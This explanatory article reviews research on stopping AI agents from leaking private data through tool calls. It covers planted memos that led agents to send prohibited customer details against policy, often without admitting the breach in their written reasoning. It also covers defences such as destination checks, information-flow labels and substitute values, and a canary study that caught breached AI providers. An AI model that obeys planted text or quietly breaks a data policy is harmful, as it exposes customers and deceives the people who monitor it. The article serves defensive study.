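An attacker can leak private data through a tool call that is part of the agent's normal task, without making the agent contact a suspicious address. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied planted text that persuades an agent to include extra private data in such a call. Their agent had to prepare background for a product offer, and its context included an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. A policy prohibited using these details for that purpose, but in most sessions a memo from an untrusted source claimed that they were required.

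Agents running on five models from DeepSeek and Anthropic put at least one prohibited detail into the tool arguments in 60 of 120 sessions. In those sessions, they copied an average of 3.25 of the four details. Clearer rules helped, but not reliably.

| What the model was told about the policy | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 30 |
| Use as little data as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four details | 14 of 30 |
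| The same, with the permitted purpose stated and priority over any memo | 8 of 30 |

Of the 90 sessions with a stated restriction, 40 leaked. Under the strictest wording, the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions and the two DeepSeek models in none. Each model had only six sessions per policy, too few to rank the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overall leak rate, 5 of 24 sessions, but only 14 of its responses contained arguments that the researchers could read.

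The 60 leaks also can't all be the result of planted text. A sixth of the sessions had no memo, only empty fields for the private details, and the paper does not report how many of those leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues had already found that agents often send unneeded data to tools without an attacker. The test used one synthetic task, and the researchers captured the arguments locally, so no data reached an outside party.

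Even so, a connector filter can't control where data go after retrieval. An agent may need a customer's occupation to route a complaint to the right team, but that doesn't permit it to send the occupation to a marketing service. Monitoring the agent's written explanations would not be enough either, because in the experiment's 26 DeepSeek sessions with a leak, the agent never acknowledged in writing that it was making an exception to the policy.

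Dong and colleagues propose a monitor outside the model that checks each argument of a call before the call goes out. It compares the value's source, the task's purpose, the destination and the field with a list of permitted uses. In a test on prepared calls, it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three permitted ones. But it recognises only exact values and conversions registered in advance. Most of the leaks detected in AgentLeak were paraphrases, so such a monitor could miss many real leaks.

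### Checking the destination

Another approach assumes that the agent may follow a planted instruction and limits where its actions can go. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) does this using the separate fields that most tools already return. An email tool, for example, returns the sender's address in its own field, apart from the message body. An attacker usually controls the body, so an address that appears only there deserves less trust.

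Before the agent sends a message, shares a file or makes a payment, SPILLWAY checks the destination. A destination the user named passes this check. One that came from a tool output passes only if it appeared in a field meant for identities, such as sender or payment recipient, and does not also appear in free text. SPILLWAY refuses most other destinations. The decision is a lookup, so the attacker cannot change it by rewording the message.

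If an employee asks the support agent to answer Pellow's ticket, the agent can reply to the address in the sender field. SPILLWAY blocks the agent from following a request in the ticket's text to send a copy of her account history to another address.

This rule would block some legitimate requests, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes. Fixed rules allow some of these, and a language model can review others. SPILLWAY also removes text that looks like a planted instruction before the agent reads it. The reviewing model cannot approve a destination that appeared in the removed text, so an attacker cannot get one approved simply by manipulating the model.

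Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY on AgentDojo with 2,847 attacks across three models. None of the attacks sent data or money to an attacker's destination, compared with an average of 30.5% without a defence. When there were no attacks, the agents completed slightly fewer tasks on average with SPILLWAY (52.2%) than without it (54.0%). Under attack, they completed more tasks with SPILLWAY (47.4%) than without it (41.7%), because they spent less effort on the attacker's instructions.

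On the Slack tasks, completion without attacks fell from about 68% to 57%, a larger drop than the average across all four environments. Completion in the other three changed little or rose slightly. An organisation whose agent mostly passes messages between people should therefore expect a larger drop in completion than the average.

Part of the security result was also predictable, since one of the removal rules targets the template that AgentDojo's standard attack uses. But on the one model where the researchers tested the destination check without the removal step, it still achieved zero, so the template rule does not explain the whole result.

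SPILLWAY did slightly less well against stronger attacks. When the researchers replayed attacks from a model trained to produce them, 0.6% succeeded, compared with 56.8% without a defence. In one set of banking attacks that they had not used in development, 1.4% succeeded. However, the attacks came from existing collections and did not adapt to SPILLWAY. Adaptive attacks raised the failure rate of Bhagwatkar and colleagues' output filter to 30%. SPILLWAY's basic lookup should be less vulnerable to such attacks, but the rules and the reviewing model that make exceptions still need to be tested against them.

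The guarantee also depends on attackers being unable to write in the trusted fields. This assumption is weak for email, because any stranger who sends a message appears in the sender field. Lim and colleagues ran 126 tests in which the attacker was the sender. Only one attack worked on the undefended agent, and SPILLWAY blocked it. One blocked attack is little evidence, and a ticket system would face this situation every day.

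Checking the destination also doesn't ensure that the content is appropriate. SPILLWAY would allow an email to Pellow containing another customer's card number, or a call to an approved marketing tool containing a prohibited income bracket. Redaction helps here because it limits what data the agent could send.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control can deal with both the destination and the content. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that attaches two labels to every piece of data an agent handles. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and the integrity label records whether the data come from a trusted source.

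When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label in each case. It is untrusted if either piece was untrusted, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

For example, suppose support and billing staff may read Pellow's ticket, while billing and fraud staff may read an internal note about her account. Then only billing staff may read a summary of both.

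Software outside the model applies two rules before each tool call. The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision. It may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second rule would stop the support agent from emailing another customer's details to Pellow, if those details were labeled correctly. Costa and colleagues point out that this rule alone doesn't prevent an injection, but it limits the harm.

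Under strict labels, every decision an agent makes after reading one outside email counts as dependent on untrusted text, so the first rule would block nearly every later action. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text outside the main model's context and gives the model only a name for it, such as "email 1 body". The model can pass the named item to a tool without reading it. If it needs information from the contents, it can query a separate model that has no tools.

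The design can also limit that separate model to a short answer, such as yes or no, which gives an attacker very little room to influence the main model, but Costa and colleagues did not include this limit in their experiments. The table shows their AgentDojo results with GPT-4o.

| Agent | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
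| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The task figures are for runs without an attack. The checks stopped every attack with either agent, so the main benefit of FIDES is that the agent can complete more tasks. Its headline gain of 8 percentage points is relative to an ordinary agent with the same checks. Average completion across the four areas fell from about 84% with an unprotected agent to 50% with FIDES, a drop most organisations would find hard to accept.

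A better model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, mainly because o1 made better use of the stored items. Both models date from 2024, and stronger ones would probably do better. But some of the loss is deliberate, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and a system that refuses to act on untrusted text can't do that safely.

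In May 2026, Microsoft added protections against prompt injection to its Agent Framework, apparently based on FIDES. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) argues that most agents in use still rely on a defensive prompt or a hand-written list of what to allow, and that both can fail without anyone noticing.

FIDES assumes that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. It also controls only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, might still infer something about the data behind those choices.

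Most importantly, the labels must be correct. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so it would have to mark far more of its data as untrusted or accept some risk.

Connectors are a natural place to attach the labels because they have information about where each item came from. Costa and colleagues put software around each tool that labelled data as the tool read it. They treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. This rule requires no human judgement, but it could stop an employee from sharing Pellow's ticket with a colleague who had not received the original email.

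## What redaction costs the agent's work

An agent often needs exact names, file paths and account numbers to call its next tool, so redaction disrupts its work more than a chatbot's. In one set of 200 tasks, replacing private values with generic labels cut success from at least 93.5% to 2.5%. Using substitutes that a local program can turn back into the real values avoided most of that loss. These substitutes hide the real values from the model provider, but whoever receives the agent's tool calls can still see them.

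### Why agents need exact values

A chatbot that drafts a reply to Ruth Pellow can work with a placeholder. It writes "Dear [PERSON]", and software puts her name back before the employee reads the draft. But the support agent has to find her in the customer database, compare two charges and call the payment tool. Searching for "[PERSON]" finds nothing. If the filter has replaced every card number with the same label, the agent also can't tell whether the two charges went to one card or two.

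Errors build up because each step depends on the one before. If redaction made each tool call fail 10% of the time, an agent that needed five successful calls in a row, with no retries, would finish about 59% of its tasks.

How much a substitute harms the work depends on what the agent does with the value. To refund Pellow, the agent only has to copy her card number, so any consistent substitute works as long as something restores the real number before the payment goes through. But if the agent has to check whether a customer is over 18, an invented birth date may give the wrong answer, and restoring the real date afterwards won't correct that answer.

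Redaction harms the agent's work partly because filters remove the wrong things, such as the fractions that Presidio mistook for dates. Rules that ignore the recipient also do harm. They lowered task completion in El Yagoubi and colleagues' stricter test and removed most permitted disclosures in Ogundoyin and Ikram's test.

### Why Salesforce turned masking off for its agents

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, built masking into its AI products and then disabled it for Agentforce, its agent platform. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* explains why. The masking finds sensitive data by its text pattern or by the security classification of the database field it came from.

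Salesforce says it disabled masking because it added delay, it interfered with the parts of Agentforce that plan and carry out actions, and many customers reported less accurate answers. In the company's example, a user asks an agent to look up a customer account and list similar ones. The agent can't tell which accounts are similar if the filter has hidden the first account's details.

Realistic substitutes would not solve that problem. Salesforce describes its masked values as fictional but realistic, and an agent that used them to search for similar accounts would return the wrong list.

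The article includes no measurements, so the size of the loss is unknown. Salesforce also has a commercial interest in agents that perform well. But it had promoted masking as a central part of its privacy protection, and withdrawing it from a flagship product was awkward, so the complaints were probably substantial.

The decision appears to still be in effect. Salesforce's training page *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer* describes masking as "currently disabled for agents", but neither page has a date.

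Instead of masking data, Salesforce relies on access controls, limits that customers set on what an agent may do, and agreements that large model providers will neither keep customer data nor train on it. It also announced plans to run Anthropic's Claude models inside its own secure network. Hosting the model this way doesn't reduce accuracy, because the text doesn't change. It removes one outside recipient of the data, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending a real card number to the wrong person.

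### The Dragos test of AI providers

Customers normally cannot check whether a provider keeps its promise not to retain data. From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos tested such promises by planting secrets in nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos found that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen and zero-retention settings had been ignored.

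KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how Dragos put web links and access keys for Amazon's cloud service in its prompts. The keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that logged every attempt to use them. Each link or key appeared in only one request, so any use of it meant that someone had read that request. Dragos could then look up which model, route and privacy setting the request had used.

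Many of the requests went through routers, companies that forward a customer's request to one of many providers. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

The largest theft involved a couple of hundred keys that Dragos had sent to one provider in a few short periods in late October. Attackers took every request from those periods and tried some of the keys within hours. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. If so, a rule about what to store afterwards could not have protected the keys. At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests had a zero-retention setting, but Moore says a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

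*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of the three providers knew of the theft until Dragos told them. The providers were also processing real customers' requests, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

Sellers on an open marketplace obtained customers' data without a break-in by offering models at the lowest price, turning on logging and reading what customers sent. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, fetched the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. In one case, someone posted one of these links in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt containing it. Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it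 must have had a stored copy.

On 22 November, the router OpenRouter responded to the study in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), announcing that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (access points to particular providers' models), some of them only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Its page links to a notice from one provider, Together, about prompts that leaked in June and July, so Dragos's account is not the only evidence of such leaks.

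Two days later, the Chinese developer MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, including zero-retention ones, and had automatically opened some of them. A Chinese-language news summary, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), reports that MiniMax had stopped this on the routes it had confirmed and had deleted the links. MiniMax found no disclosure of prompts or responses to third parties in the requests it checked, apart from opening the links.

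### What the study implies for real values in prompts

The study shows that some providers leaked prompts, but not what share of providers or prompts leaked. Dragos did not name the three providers, so customers can't check whether they used one. The test would also miss a thief who copied a prompt but never tried the planted key, because the key raises an alarm only when someone tries it.

The results apply less directly to Salesforce, which has agreements with large providers and so presumably avoids the marketplaces where unknown sellers handled requests. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件*, Dragos considers connecting directly to the company that runs the model the least exposed option. Dragos warns that data can still leak through data-sharing agreements or a breach, and its tests recorded repeat visits to planted links even at some large US providers.

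A promise not to retain data restricts an honest provider but not an intruder, and it may not bind every company that handles the prompt. None of these companies can leak a value that never leaves the organisation, so McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, argues for keeping secrets out of prompts altogether. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells tools that do this, but the argument is sound for passwords and API keys. Anyone who has a stolen key can use it, and a model almost never needs to know the key. The agent needs a working key only when a tool runs.

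### How SlotGuard replaces and restores values

SlotGuard, Xia and Park's filter, is designed to supply that key only when a tool call needs it. It runs in the agent harness on the user's side and, for the length of a session, keeps a table that matches each real value to its substitute. The model works only with the substitutes. When it calls a tool, a trusted local program looks up the real values and puts them into the call.

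SlotGuard treats details that identify people or systems, such as file paths and email addresses, differently from secrets that grant access. For identifying details it creates a handle, a label that shows the type of value and stays the same throughout the session. The code in the handle comes from

code = HMAC(session key, type and value),

where HMAC is a standard function that scrambles its input using a secret key. The same email address therefore always gets the same code within a session but a different one in the next. The secret key also prevents the guessing that works against ordinary hashing.

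File paths need more care because an agent reads meaning from their parts. Xia and Park give this example:

/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf

becomes

[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf

The original path reveals a user called Alice, an organisation called Acme and a possible plan to lay off Bob. The substitute hides all three, but the model can still see that the file is a PDF in a legal folder. If the model asks to open the file, the local program checks that the handle is in the session's table, has the expected type and leads to a permitted location, then gives the real path to the tool. The file's contents pass through the filter before they reach the model, but SlotGuard can replace only the sensitive values it detects.

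SlotGuard replaces each secret with a fake value in the same format, because a label such as "API_KEY" can lead a model to treat the key as missing or to write a command that doesn't work. The local program supplies the real key without writing it to the transcript. If the model generates a fake key itself, the table has no entry for it, so the program treats it as ordinary text.

SlotGuard also records links between a protected value and its other forms, such as a key that appears inside a longer string or in separate pieces. In a test with 852 planted credentials, SlotGuard with these links left none recoverable, while typed placeholders and invented values without the links each left 23.5% recoverable. All of the leaked credentials had been split into pieces that a reader could put back together.

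### How well agents worked with the substitutes

Xia and Park gave four models 200 synthetic tasks involving local files and credentials. They compared SlotGuard against both generic labels and typed placeholders modelled on VibeGuard, an open-source tool. Each typed placeholder contains a category and a code for the value it replaces, and software can restore the original value. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

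| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SlotGuard's substitutes | 93.5% | 100% | 98.0% | 89.5% |
| Typed placeholders | 31.5% | 21.5% | 20.5% | 38.5% |
| Generic labels | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With generic labels, all four models completed exactly 2.5% of the tasks, which suggests that the labels made nearly every task impossible however capable the model was. Typed placeholders are a fairer comparison because a program can replace them with the original values, but SlotGuard still did far better. Its advantage probably comes from keeping paths and keys in a form that a model can use in a command.

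A second test used 160 cases drawn from The Agent Company, a benchmark of simulated office work. In each case, the models had to choose the right file. They did so in 90.0% to 95.0% of cases with the original values, 87.5% to 95.0% with SlotGuard, 26.9% to 36.9% with typed placeholders and none with generic labels. The 160 cases contain only 40 different file references, each in four versions, and the models did not carry out the office tasks.

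These tasks depend heavily on exact paths and keys, so placeholders do the most harm here. Redaction would probably affect an agent that summarises complaints much less. The tasks also provide little evidence about work that depends on the meaning of a hidden value, like Salesforce's search for similar accounts. An agent can't tell from a handle for a customer's name what kind of business the customer runs.

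A smaller test tried to separate the effects of SlotGuard's parts. A small local model completed 10 of 12 tasks with SlotGuard, and six when either the invented keys or the readable path endings were removed. It completed eight with typed placeholders, a simpler method, so SlotGuard did worse than placeholders when either part was missing. With so few tasks, though, the difference could easily be chance.

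### Speed and detection in SlotGuard

Delay was one of Salesforce's complaints, but SlotGuard's basic rewriting took a median of only 14 microseconds per turn. SlotGuard's effect on total response time varied by model. Compared with typed placeholders, it cut the average from 26.2 to 5.8 seconds with Kimi-K2.6 but raised it from 1.3 to 4.7 seconds with DeepSeek-V3.2. Xia and Park could not determine why.

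The 14-microsecond figure also excludes an optional language model, which takes about 0.7 seconds per call and looks for sensitive names that rules can't recognise, such as "layoff_bob". In a test on 30 file names, the rules alone found only 40% of the sensitive ones, while the rules and model together found all of them. About one in six of the names flagged with the model was harmless, judging by the reported scores. A company that used only the rules would therefore still send many revealing file names to the provider.

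In its best privacy result, SlotGuard removed all 20,814 sensitive characters from 9,229 synthetic file paths, but the researchers had planted kinds of information that the rules were built to handle. Xia and Park have not tested SlotGuard on real company transcripts, compared it with commercial data loss prevention products, or measured whether a capable attacker could work out the hidden values from the surrounding text.

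SlotGuard also relies on the computer, tools and files on the user's side being trustworthy. That may be reasonable for a programmer's own laptop. But if another company hosts the whole agent, the program that restores the values runs on that company's servers, and the organisation has to trust that company with both the table and the original values.

### Realistic substitutes in chat

*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) applies a similar idea to chatbots. The program runs on the user's computer and replaces detected personal data with realistic invented values of the same type, so "Sarah Mitchell" might become "Ashley Wise". It then restores the originals in the reply. It also keeps two copies of the conversation, one with real values for the user and one with substitutes for the provider. Without the second copy, each new message would send the provider the real values from earlier in the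 conversation.

Jathanna compared this method with Presidio's placeholders on 1,124 questions written by a language model. On a standard measure, the questions with realistic substitutes were 94.85% similar in meaning to the originals, and those with placeholders were 81.59% similar. This is weak evidence that realistic substitutes lead to better answers, because a sentence with an ordinary name in it naturally resembles the original more than one with a tag, and Jathanna did not measure the quality of the model's replies. SlotGuard's tests are more useful for agents because they measured whether the models could do the work.

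Jathanna also tested whether Claude Haiku, a small language model, could guess the hidden values in 100 of the questions. It recovered three of 196 values behind placeholders (one person's name and two places) and none behind realistic substitutes. Jathanna suggests that placeholders make guessing easier by marking where something is missing. That may be right, but three correct guesses are too few to establish it, because all three would come from placeholders one time in eight even if both methods were equally safe.

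The paper argues that a stronger model would do no better, because the invented values are random and unrelated to the real ones. This is true of the substitutes, but a stronger model could do better with the rest of the text. Jathanna acknowledges that describing someone as the only radiologist at a particular hospital can identify them. Mentioning Pellow's job as a harbour pilot can do the same.

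The detection results also deserve some caution. Jathanna tuned the detector's thresholds on the same questions used to test it. The paper reports that no real value reached the provider, even though the detector missed about 2% of card numbers and 1% of names. Detections with slightly wrong boundaries might explain this discrepancy, as they probably did in Sadani and Kumar's test.

Realistic substitutes have a drawback when the answer depends on the real value. Someone who asks for a pharmacy near home would get useless results if the program replaced the address with one in another city. For such questions, SurrogateShield changes only the house number, by two to eight. The answer stays useful, but the provider learns which street the person lives on.

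Failed restorations are also harder to notice with invented names, because a leftover one looks normal in an email, while a leftover "[PERSON]" is obviously a mistake. If a model shortens the invented name "Jonathon Reed" to "Reed", the program may not recognise it and restore the real name. Jathanna found no such failures in the test, but warns that they could occur in practice. In a chat, a leftover invented name may confuse the user, but an agent might act on it and open another customer's record or write to a stranger.

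### Where restored values go

SurrogateShield restores values on the user's own screen, so the people who see them usually know them already. An agent's tools often send data elsewhere. Once a local program has put Pellow's real card number into a tool call, the number may go to the payment processor, but it could also go to a marketing service or into a misaddressed email.

Reversible substitution therefore protects data mainly from the model provider. SlotGuard checks that a handle is genuine and, for a file path, that the location is permitted. It doesn't check whether the recipient of a message is allowed to have the value. Xia and Park state that SlotGuard cannot stop theft through planted instructions. An agent that has never seen a real API key can still be tricked into sending the substitute, and a program that restores values in every call would then replace it with the real key.

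Deletion is safer in this respect because a deleted value cannot be restored. An organisation could delete any value that the task's tools do not need, such as the API key that Pellow pasted by accident, and use reversible substitutes for the rest. It could also restore each value only in a particular field of a particular tool, so that a card number returns only in the payment tool's card field. This resembles the checks on recipients and destinations that Ogundoyin and Ikram, and Lim and colleagues, tested, and it would need the same accurate list of who may receive what.

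Tools can also return real values to the model. A payment tool might repeat the card number in its confirmation, and the filter has to replace it again before the confirmation enters the transcript. An exact copy is easy to find because the number is already in the table, but the last four digits alone might not match any entry.

The table becomes a valuable target because it pairs every real value with its substitute. SurrogateShield encrypts its table and keeps it on the user's device. This protects the data if someone steals the device, but Jathanna notes that malicious software with full control of the device could still read the encryption key in memory.
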